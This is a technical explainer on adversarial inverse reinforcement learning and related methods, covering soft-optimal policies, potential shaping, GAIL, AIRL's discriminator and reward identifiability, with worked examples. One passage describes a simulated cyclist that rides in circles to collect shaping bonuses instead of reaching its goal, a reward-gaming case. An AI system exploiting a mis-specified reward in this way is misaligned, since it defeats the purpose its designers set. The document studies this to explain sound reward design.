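# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its non-adversarial successors: when a reward can be recovered from demonstrations

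## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the basic notions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour, such as a driver's routes, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or act. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control of a system reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from observed choices.

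Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, finds a reward by training a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Later methods drop the classifier. Both kinds can produce a learner that behaves like the expert, but it is harder to determine whether the reward they return is the expert's own.

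### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed.

An office worker eats lunch each day in either the canteen or a café. The state is today's lunch place, and the action is which way the worker will turn out of the office door tomorrow. Left always leads to the café and right always leads to the canteen. On day zero, the worker eats in the canteen. The reward is log 9 (about 2.20) for a café lunch and 0 for a canteen lunch. Logarithms are natural throughout, and log 9 keeps the later figures round. The discount factor is 1/2, far lower than anyone would use in practice, to keep the arithmetic easy.

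A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Suppose the worker turns left with probability 3/4, whatever today's lunch was. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. From day one onwards the worker is at the café with probability 3/4, so the café's occupancy is 3/4 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.75. The canteen's occupancy is 1 for day zero plus 0.25 for later days, or 1.25. Multiplying a state's occupancy by π(a|s) gives the occupancy of a state-action pair. The expected discounted reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all pairs, here 0.75 × 2.20 ≈ 1.65. Two policies with the same state-action occupancies therefore have the same expected discounted reward under any reward on states and actions.

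### Soft-optimality

An agent that cared only about reward would turn left every day. Real people are less consistent, and a strict maximiser's behaviour is also awkward to infer a reward from because, as Cao and colleagues note, it typically uses one action per state and its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. The standard remedy is to add an entropy bonus, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), to the reward at every step. Entropy is highest when the policy gives every action equal probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is useful for modelling humans because a suboptimal action can be treated as a random mistake, so no demonstration is impossible under the model.

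The policy that maximises reward plus entropy is the soft-optimal policy. Two functions that refer to each other describe it:

Q(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state. Q is the soft Q-function, the worth of taking action a now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. V is the soft value function; its log-sum-exp is a smoothed version of "take the best Q". The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, and the soft-optimal policy satisfies

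log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

In each state the agent picks π to maximise Σ π(a|s)(Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)). By the definition of V, the values exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) sum to one over the actions, so they form a probability distribution. The quantity to maximise equals V(s) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to that distribution. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π(a|s) is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

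The equations for the lunch example have an exact solution, with V = log 16 at the canteen and V = log 144 at the café. From the canteen, turning left has Q = ½ log 144 = log 12 and turning right has Q = ½ log 16 = log 4, so the probability of a left turn is 12/16 = 3/4. After a café lunch, V and both Q-values are higher by log 9, so the probability is still 3/4. The worker's random choice between turns is therefore exactly soft-optimal for this reward. The canteen's value, log 16 ≈ 2.77, is the sum of 1.65 of expected reward and 1.12 of discounted entropy.

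A state's soft value, unlike its ordinary value, increases with the number of good options beyond it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A model that picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the ordinary Q-value gives the third route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. With soft values, the shared stretch is worth log 2 more because two routes lie beyond it, so each route gets a probability of one third.

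### The inverse problem and its ambiguities

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. The states, actions, transition law and discount factor are known, or can at least be sampled, and a record of the expert's behaviour is available.

Knowing the reward can help predict behaviour when circumstances change and a copy of the old policy would fail. If the café and the canteen swap premises, a copy of the worker's policy still turns left three days in four, which now leads to the canteen. Someone who knows that the worker likes the café can recompute the policy and predict a switch to right turns. Cao and colleagues link this to the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that people's decision rules shift with their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules mispredicts. Ziebart and colleagues used an inferred reward to predict routes to different destinations. They took GPS traces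 of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and treated each destination as a separate decision process with one common set of reward weights on road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the fitted reward shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for the fastest route. A policy copied from trips to the airport could not predict routes to the station in this way. The roads stayed the same, so this is a mild test of transfer.

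Demonstrations don't determine a reward, for two reasons. The first is that many policies fit the same demonstrations. If the expert turns left at seven of ten lunches, the probability of turning left could be 0.7, 0.75 or many other values, and the demonstrations give no information about states the expert never visits. Cao and colleagues point out that more data resolves this if every state keeps recurring, because simply counting the actions taken in each state then converges to the true policy.

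Methods that match only summary statistics still have this problem even with unlimited data. Many of them match feature expectations, the discounted sum of state features that a policy collects on average. Suppose the only feature is "eating at the café" and the expert's expectation is 0.75. A worker who turns left towards the café every time after a canteen lunch, but only with probability 1/3 after a café lunch, also scores exactly 0.75, despite a different daily pattern from the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues break such ties with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the features, and so assumes the least beyond them. This worker's policy has a discounted entropy of about 0.48, while a policy of turning left with probability 3/4 every day has 1.12, so the principle selects the latter.

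The other gap is that many rewards fit one policy, and more data doesn't close it. If the expert is a strict maximiser, demonstrations can't even rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. Soft-optimality helps a good deal. A zero reward would make the worker turn left half the time, which doesn't match the data. Doubling the reward would raise the probability from 3/4 to 9/10, so the scale of the reward also affects behaviour. Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that for any value function, there is a reward that fits both it and the policy.

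### Potential shaping

The best-known family of interchangeable rewards comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition does not change the optimal policy, where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Porteus had a version of this result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. The 1999 theorem concerns strict maximisers, and Gleave and Toyer prove the counterpart for soft-optimal policies.

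Give the canteen a potential of 0 and the café a potential of 4.

| Today → tomorrow | Reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Q before | Q after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canteen → canteen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1/4 |
| canteen → café | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 3/4 |
| café → canteen | 2.20 | −4 | −1.80 | 3.58 | −0.42 | 1/4 |
| café → café | 2.20 | −2 | 0.20 | 4.68 | 0.68 | 3/4 |

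Under the shaped reward, a café lunch earns at most 0.20, and a canteen lunch earns 2 if the café comes next. Yet the café's two Q-values and its soft value have all dropped by 4 (the soft value from 4.97 to 0.97), so the advantages Q − V are unchanged. In general, Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s) solve the soft equations for the shaped reward, and Φ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Alternatively, the shaping terms along a path telescope to −Φ of the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every path from a given starting state by the same amount.

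Bonuses without this structure can stop an agent from completing its task. Klassen's seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that receives −1 per move and 100 at its goal. If every move in the right direction earns an extra 3, a move forward and a move back net +1, so without discounting, circling forever is better than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, the move back loses the 3, so the round trip nets −2, as it did before shaping.

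Ng and colleagues also show a converse, that any other addition to the reward can make the policy suboptimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. More changes are harmless in a single known environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises them task by task.

If the potential Φ is set to V, the shaped reward in the lunch example equals the advantage, which is log 3/4 ≈ −0.29 for going to the café and log 1/4 ≈ −1.39 for going to the canteen. This reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. After the café and canteen swap premises, it still leads the worker to the café if its values are attached to the places, but it leads the worker left, to the canteen, if they are attached to the turns. Demonstrations from before the swap are equally consistent with both readings.

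### The maximum-entropy likelihood

To fit a reward to data, give it adjustable parameters θ and choose those that make the demonstrations most probable under the soft-optimal policy π_θ. With discounting, the log-likelihood is the expert's average of Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t). Replace log π_θ by Q − V and write out Q. The value terms then telescope, much as the potentials did, and what remains is

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − V_θ(s₀),

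where s₀ is the starting state. A reward scores well if it pays the expert a lot compared with the most that any policy could get from it, entropy included.

The gradient is a difference of two averages:

∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ] − E_π_θ[ Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) ].

The subtracted term is the derivative of V_θ. Differentiating a log-sum-exp gives an average over actions weighted by the soft-optimal policy, and repeating this at each time step gives the full discounted sum. When the reward is linear in some features, the gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the soft-optimal policy's. Ziebart and colleagues derived this form without discounting.

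Let θ be the unknown reward for a café lunch. The expert's average café occupancy is 0.75. At θ = 0, the soft-optimal policy turns left half the time and its café occupancy is 0.5, so the gradient is +0.25 and θ should rise. At θ = 4.39, twice the true value, the occupancy is 0.9 and the gradient is −0.15. The gradient is zero at θ = 2.20. This recovers the true reward only because the model has a single unknown and fixes the canteen's reward at zero. In a model with more unknowns, the shaped rewards in the table would fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

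The 2008 version of the model assigns probabilities to whole paths. If transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Applied to random transitions, that formula in effect lets the agent choose a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe route to a goal and a shortcut that ends half the time in a state worth −100. The path model penalises the lucky outcome by only log 2, so it can favour the shortcut. Ziebart's later formulation avoids this error by counting only the entropy of the agent's own choices, which leads to the soft-optimal policy defined above.

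The second average in the gradient takes the most computation. The expert's average can be computed from the recorded data, but the second requires the soft-optimal policy for the current θ. Finding that policy means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and it must be solved again after each step in θ. Listing all paths is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Ziebart and colleagues could use dynamic programming on a road network of over 300,000 segments because they had the map. For a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics, each gradient step would require a separate training run. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Levine and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2016, instead keeps a single policy, improves it a little after each change in the reward, and reweights its samples to estimate the average under π_θ.

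### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, which also trains two models side by side. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures. A discriminator receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that a given one is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to classify better and updating the generator to make it classify worse. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples, so a sample three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets 3/4. If the discriminator is always the best one for the current generator, the generator does best when p_g equals p_data, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2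 everywhere. This solution is a saddle point of the objective when both players can be any function, but the result does not show that alternating gradient steps reach it. AIRL uses a policy as the generator and builds the reward into the discriminator.

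## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: the game and its discriminator

### Guided cost learning

AIRL came out of attempts to estimate the likelihood gradient in environments with unknown dynamics. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses the path model, in which a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) with total reward r(τ) has probability exp(r(τ))/Z. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The paper estimates Z by importance sampling, drawing trajectories from a distribution q with known density and averaging exp(r(τ))/q(τ).

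If q rarely produces the high-reward trajectories that dominate the sum, the estimate of Z varies widely from batch to batch. Guided cost learning therefore uses its policy as q and keeps training it for high reward and high entropy. The best q for estimating Z is the model's distribution over expert trajectories, so a successful run yields both a reward and a policy that imitates the expert.

Finn and colleagues found that the learned reward was less reusable than the policy trained alongside it. They trained a PR2 robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. The robot succeeded in every trial of the dish task, whereas an earlier sampling method never succeeded. On the pouring task, with the cup in new positions, the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded in 84.7% of trials, but a new policy trained on the finished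 reward succeeded in only 34%. They concluded that for complex motions the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### A discriminator over whole trajectories

Guided cost learning turns out to be a generative adversarial network with an unusual discriminator, as Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved. A normal discriminator has to learn the ratio p/(p + q) from samples, where p is the density of the data and q that of the generator. When the generator is a policy, q is already known from its action probabilities, so only the expert's density needs a model:

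D(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), with p̂(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z.

In an environment with random transitions, both densities also contain the transition probabilities, which cancel. D can therefore be computed without knowing the dynamics.

The proof treats the usual classification loss as a function of r and Z. Setting its derivative with respect to Z to zero gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z, with half the samples from the expert and half from the learner. At that Z, the loss's gradient with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of guided cost learning's estimated negative log-likelihood, provided the importance weights are held fixed. The learner's loss, log(1 − D) − log D, simplifies to log q(τ) − r(τ) + log Z, so minimising its average is the same as maximising reward plus entropy.

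This discriminator is optimal when exp(r(τ))/Z equals the expert's density, regardless of the learner's current policy. An ordinary discriminator's target changes with every generator update. The paper containing the proof gives the fixed target as a reason to expect more stable training, but it includes no runs of the algorithm.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a different aim. They wanted the expert's policy without the expense of recovering a reward first. Their method, GAIL, uses a normal discriminator on single state-action pairs and looks for a saddle point of

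E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

The discriminator maximises this expression and the learner's policy π minimises it. H is the policy's discounted entropy and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. (In their own notation D is the probability that the data came from the learner, so the two logarithms trade places.)

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) derives its objective by showing that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted reward is the dual of finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The reward values are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that the two measures match at each state-action pair. Exact matching is impractical because a few demonstrations leave most pairs with an estimated expert occupancy of zero. GAIL replaces the constraint with a penalty that, with the best discriminator, equals the Jensen–Shannon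 divergence between the two measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts*, a paper on multi-agent imitation, still described GAIL this way in 2026.

The learner's reward in GAIL is −log(1 − D). If λ is zero and the learner has matched the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, so every action in every state gets a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training a new policy on this reward would not favour the expert's behaviour over any other. With λ above zero, the solution is a little more random than the expert and D stays slightly away from 1/2. However, Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their nine tasks.

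GAIL worked well as an imitation method. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert at every dataset size. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, never got past 60% of the expert's performance on the humanoid.

However, a high score in such tasks doesn't require an informative reward. Gleave and Toyer cite the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward for each step before the fall, and none afterwards, is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent.

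### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL combines GAIL's single state-action pairs with the structured discriminator of the trajectory version. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a learned real-valued function, and π(a|s) is the learner's current action probability, which the program computes and fills in. The formula needs no separate Z because f can absorb it.

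The reason for switching from trajectories to state-action pairs is practical. If the expert is 1.1 times as likely as the learner to take the recorded action at every step, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce a given 100-step trajectory. A discriminator can then tell expert from learner with near certainty, which gives the learner little guidance. When Fu and colleagues ran the trajectory version, which they call GAN-GCL, the discriminator overfitted easily and the learner did poorly.

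The learner's reward is the log-odds of D. Both log D and log(1 − D) contain the same denominator, so it cancels:

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the learner's own actions, −log π is the policy's entropy. The learner is therefore doing entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as its reward. (One formula in the paper's background section has the opposite sign, which would train the learner to be caught. The algorithm itself has the right one.)

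The reward contains π, so its values go out of date as soon as the policy changes. This doesn't affect a small policy-gradient step, since the extra term from differentiating −log π averages to zero under π. But a learner trained to completion against frozen values would always take the action with the largest f − log π, losing the randomness it is supposed to match.

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. Someone at a drinks machine chooses tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2. This behavior is soft-optimal for a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39 for tea and 0 for coffee. The learner starts by choosing each drink half the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 for tea and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 for coffee. Solving its formula for f gives exp f = 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee.

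| | Learner's probability | D | f | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, at the start | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Coffee, at the start | 0.5 | 0.29 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Tea, at the end | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Coffee, at the end | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 0 |

The learner's reward pushes it towards tea until it presses left with probability 0.8, and then becomes zero. GAIL's discriminator would go through the same values of D and also finish at 1/2, which doesn't reveal the preference for tea. In AIRL, f still encodes that preference, because the formula for D accounts for log π separately. Each value of f is the true reward minus log 5.

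### The discriminator's gradient and the likelihood gradient

AIRL is meant to solve the maximum-entropy likelihood problem, so a discriminator update should change f in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. Let θ be the parameters of f. Differentiating gives ∇log D = (1 − D)∇f and ∇log(1 − D) = −D∇f, so the discriminator's objective has the gradient

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f].

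The likelihood gradient is E_expert[∇r] − E_π_θ[∇r]. If D is 1/2 on every pair, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient, with f in place of r. D is 1/2 whenever f is the log of the learner's current policy (exp f = π), even if the learner does not match the expert.

In the original derivation, the subtracted term is an importance-sampling estimate of the average under the model, and the two gradients agree once the learner is optimal for f. Gleave and Toyer add the condition that f must already be the soft advantage of some reward, and the drinks machine example shows why this condition is necessary.

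If f is 0 for both buttons, the learner that presses each button half the time is soft-optimal, but D is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for both. The discriminator's gradient is 0.8 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ −0.07 for tea and 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ −0.27 for coffee. The likelihood gradient is +0.3 for tea and −0.3 for coffee. A discriminator update would therefore lower f for tea, while a likelihood update would raise it.

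Subtracting log 2 from both values of f leaves the preferences unchanged, but exp f is now 0.5 for each button and D is 1/2. The gradient becomes +0.15 for tea and −0.15 for coffee, half the likelihood gradient. The earlier mismatch arose because f also has to fit a normalising constant, which has no effect on the likelihood. Even in that earlier step, tea gained on coffee because its value fell by less.

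With more than one state, Gleave and Toyer's theorem also requires deterministic transitions and no discounting. Under those conditions, a soft advantage is the underlying reward plus potential shaping, so both have the same soft-optimal policy, and the shaping terms cancel out of the gradient. People routinely use AIRL with discounting, even though the discriminator's loss weights all time steps equally and a discounted likelihood does not. Training also does not ensure that f stays equal to a soft advantage. Gleave and Toyer take the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges.

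### What f contains at the optimum and before it

At the optimum, the learner's policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere. The formula for D then gives exp f = π = π_E, so f = log π_E. A soft-optimal expert satisfies log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so f is the advantage under the true reward. This does not establish that training reaches the optimum.

Before the optimum, f generally contains something else as well. For a given learner, the best discriminator outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the state-action occupancies of the expert and the learner. Setting AIRL's formula equal to this, as *f-IRL* (2020) does, and solving for f gives

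f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)),

where d_E and d_π are the state occupancies. The drinks machine has only one state, so the last term is zero and f was right from the start. In the lunch example, a learner that turns left half the time has a café occupancy of 0.5, against the expert's 0.75, and a canteen occupancy of 1.5, against 1.25. The best f is then too high by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 at the café and too low by 0.18 at the canteen. By moving to single pairs, AIRL gave up the fixed target of the trajectory version. If training stops early, f partly reflects where the learner has been going.

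With this f, the learner's reward is log(ρ_E/ρ_π). *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) concludes that AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancies, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), which heavily penalises the learner for going where the expert rarely goes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) agrees about the divergence but notes that AIRL's reward differs subtly from the standard adversarial one. *f-IRL* rejects the equivalence between AIRL and minimising this divergence, because the 2019 derivation assumes an ordinary discriminator and AIRL's contains π.

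That objection matters little when f can be any function and the discriminator is optimal, because setting f = log π + log(D/(1 − D)) gives any desired output D. It matters more when f has a restricted form, because that form may rule out the optimal discriminator. It also matters when the learner trains for a long time against a fixed f, because it then approaches the soft-optimal policy for that f, which need not be the policy closest to the expert's.

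### Separating the reward from the shaping

An advantage explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but is a poor reward to use in another environment. Fu and colleagues call it "heavily entangled" because it scores each action by what the optimal policy did in the original environment. In the drinks machine, f assigns values to the buttons, so a policy trained on it would press the wrong button if the tea and the coffee changed places, just as the office worker went wrong by assigning values to the turns.

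Their remedy is to restrict the form of f:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward to be kept, and depends only on the current state. The other two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. They are needed because a state-only function can't equal the advantage, which depends on the action. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward is state-only, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so f can match it with g = r and h = V. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment also meets their decomposability condition, which the next section examines, any f that matches the advantage must have this g and h, up to constants.

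The lunch example meets the requirements. From either place, f must be log 3/4 for a move to the café and log 1/4 for a move to the canteen. With γ = 1/2, that gives four equations:

g(canteen) + ½h(café) − h(canteen) = log 3/4

g(canteen) + ½h(canteen) − h(canteen) = log 1/4

g(café) + ½h(café) − h(café) = log 3/4

g(café) + ½h(canteen) − h(café) = log 1/4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ½(h(café) − h(canteen)) = log 3, so h is higher at the café by log 9. Subtracting the second from the fourth shows that g is also higher at the café by log 9 ≈ 2.20, which is how much higher the worker's true reward is for a café lunch. One constant remains free, since adding k to g and 2k to h everywhere leaves the equations unchanged. If the café and the canteen swap locations, a policy trained on g will turn right three days in four, as the worker would.

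The split works only if the actions lead to different states. With a single state, g(s) + γh(s) − h(s) is the same for both buttons of the drinks machine, so this form can't express a preference for tea. The model would need separate states for having tea and having coffee. When transitions are random, Fu and colleagues treat f(s,a,s′) as a one-sample estimate of the advantage, but Gleave and Toyer point out that if two actions with different advantages can lead to the same next state, no function of s and s′ can equal both advantages.

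### The training loop

AIRL begins with expert trajectories, an untrained policy and untrained g and h, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy π to collect trajectories.
2. Update g and h so that D better separates the expert's transitions from the learner's, with π(a|s) filled in.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the learner's transitions.
4. Improve π on that reward with any policy-optimisation method.

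At the end of training, π is enough to imitate the expert, while g can be used elsewhere as the reward for training a new policy.

In the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g, a small neural network for h, and trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. To reduce forgetting, they also trained the discriminator on learner samples from the previous 20 iterations. A discriminator trained only on the latest samples can stop penalising mistakes that the learner no longer makes, and the final reward can then fail when a new policy starts from scratch and makes those mistakes again. Reusing old samples departs from the derivation, which assumes that all the learner's data come from the policy that appears in D.

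Another discrepancy arises in tasks where episodes end. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL can't learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, because the discriminator's data stop there. Implementations often treat that reward as zero, which can favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert wanted.

### Experiments from 2017

The original experiments first tested AIRL in small random environments where the true reward was known. Each had 16 states and 4 actions, and gave a reward of 1 for any action taken in one particular state. Fu and colleagues ran AIRL with a state-only g and with a g that could also depend on the action. After they shifted the rewards to a common mean, the state-only version matched the true reward, while the state-action version gave a shaped one, as expected from the advantage result. The transition matrices were randomly generated, and the transitions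 themselves were probably stochastic. If so, the method succeeded here outside the deterministic setting of the proof.

They also compared how well AIRL and GAIL imitate an expert in the same environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
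| Random policy | −108.1 | −988.4 | −654.5 | −11.5 |
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | 460.6 | −670.7 | −261.5 | −10.6 |
| GAIL | 1358.7 | 1642.8 | −226.0 | 140.2 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 1238.6 | 1839.8 | −204.7 | 139.1 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1089.3 | 891.9 | −221.5 | 136.4 |
| Expert | 1537.9 | 1811.2 | −179.6 | 141.1 |

AIRL with a state-action reward did about as well as GAIL. It scored higher on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, lower on Ant (a simulated four-legged robot), and almost the same on Swimmer. The means are reported without a measure of spread, so the 120-point gap on Ant may be noise. Learning a reward did not seem to make imitation worse, contrary to the common belief at the time that it was an inefficient, indirect way to imitate. The trajectory version came close to these scores only on Pendulum, and on Swimmer it barely beat the random policy.

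The AIRL variant that did best here learns a reward that tends towards an advantage function, which transfers badly. The state-only variant, the one with a recovery theorem, scored nearly as well on Pendulum and Swimmer but only half as well on Half-Cheetah. One possible reason is that the standard Half-Cheetah reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action and so can't be represented by a function of the state alone. Fu and colleagues tested the recovered rewards separately by using them to train new policies in a maze with a moved wall and on an ant with two disabled legs.

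## When demonstrations determine the reward

In the lunch example, only one pair of functions g and h fitted the worker's behaviour, up to a constant, and g was the worker's true reward. In other environments, the learner can match the expert exactly while g is still wrong. Whether g is correct depends on the transition law and on what we assume about the reward.

### One reward for every value function

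Suppose one knows the expert's policy π exactly, and π gives every action some probability. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s′) | s,a ]

No other reward can qualify, because this is log π = Q − V solved for r. The part that needs a proof is that the reward in the formula really has v as its value function. Let V be the soft value function that it does have. Putting r into the soft equations gives

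exp(V(s) − v(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γE[ V(s′) − v(s′) | s,a ] ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so the smallest value of V − v must be at least γ times that value. This is impossible for a negative number when γ is below 1 (with γ = 0.9, −1 is less than −0.9), so V − v is never negative. The same argument applied to the largest value shows that V − v is never positive, so V equals v.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward on state-action pairs consists of nk numbers. The policy provides k − 1 independent probabilities per state, which leaves n numbers free, one v(s) for each state. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, knowing the policy exactly determines only 300 of the reward's 400 degrees of freedom. Setting v to zero gives log π, the reward that AIRL's unrestricted f ends up with, while setting it to the expert's actual value function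 gives the true reward. Demonstrations from one environment can't distinguish between these two rewards.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward r′ disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of transition laws, if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. If the set contains only the source environment's law, every reward in the family above is disentangled. They want the set to contain every possible law, and they prove two theorems for that case, both assuming that the true reward depends only on the state.

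Under their Theorem 5.1, if the source environment meets the decomposability condition, a state-only reward r′ that yields the expert's policy there is disentangled with respect to all transition laws. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and two states that are both linked to a third are also linked to each other. The decomposability condition holds if all states are linked.

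Gleave and Toyer give examples where the condition fails. In a two-state cycle, where A always leads to B and B to A, no state can lead to both. On a checkerboard where every move goes to an adjacent square, each move changes colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one does not change behaviour, because the colours alternate whatever the agent does. Adding an action that stays put fixes this, as does an outer wall that leaves the agent in place when it walks into it. Fu and colleagues state that all their experimental environments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the simulated robots do.

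Theorem 5.2 is meant as the converse, that a reward r′(s,a,s′) that is disentangled with respect to all transition laws must be state-only. The proof uses a start state S from which action a leads to state A, worth +1, and action b leads to state B, worth −1. Both states lead back to S. Moving the +1 from A to action a, and the −1 from B to action b, leaves the best policy unchanged. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on the moved reward still takes action a, which now leads to B.

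The theorem holds for rewards on states and actions. Under a transition law that gives all actions the same effect, a soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward picks every action equally often, and r′ can reproduce that only if it ignores the action. The theorem is false as stated for rewards that also depend on the next state. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on s′, yet by the shaping theorem that Gleave and Toyer prove, it has the same soft-optimal policy as r under every transition law. In the S, A, B example, the reward fails because its shaping term is attached to the action and stays the same when the action leads to a different state.

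### The proof of Theorem 5.1, premise by premise

Let V and V′ be the soft value functions of r and r′ in the source environment, and let Φ = V − V′. (Fu and colleagues write f for this difference; Φ avoids a clash with the discriminator's f.)

The first premise is that r and r′ yield the same policy. Their advantages are then equal, so Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the soft equations gives

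r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ Φ(s′) | s,a ] − Φ(s).

So the two rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. This holds for any transition law.

The second premise is that both rewards are state-only. Rearranging then gives

r′(s) − r(s) + Φ(s) = γE[ Φ(s′) | s,a ].

The left-hand side doesn't contain the action, so the right-hand side can't depend on it, and the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action in a given state. This requires γ > 0, as Gleave and Toyer state explicitly. With γ = 0, a state-only reward has no influence on the choice of action.

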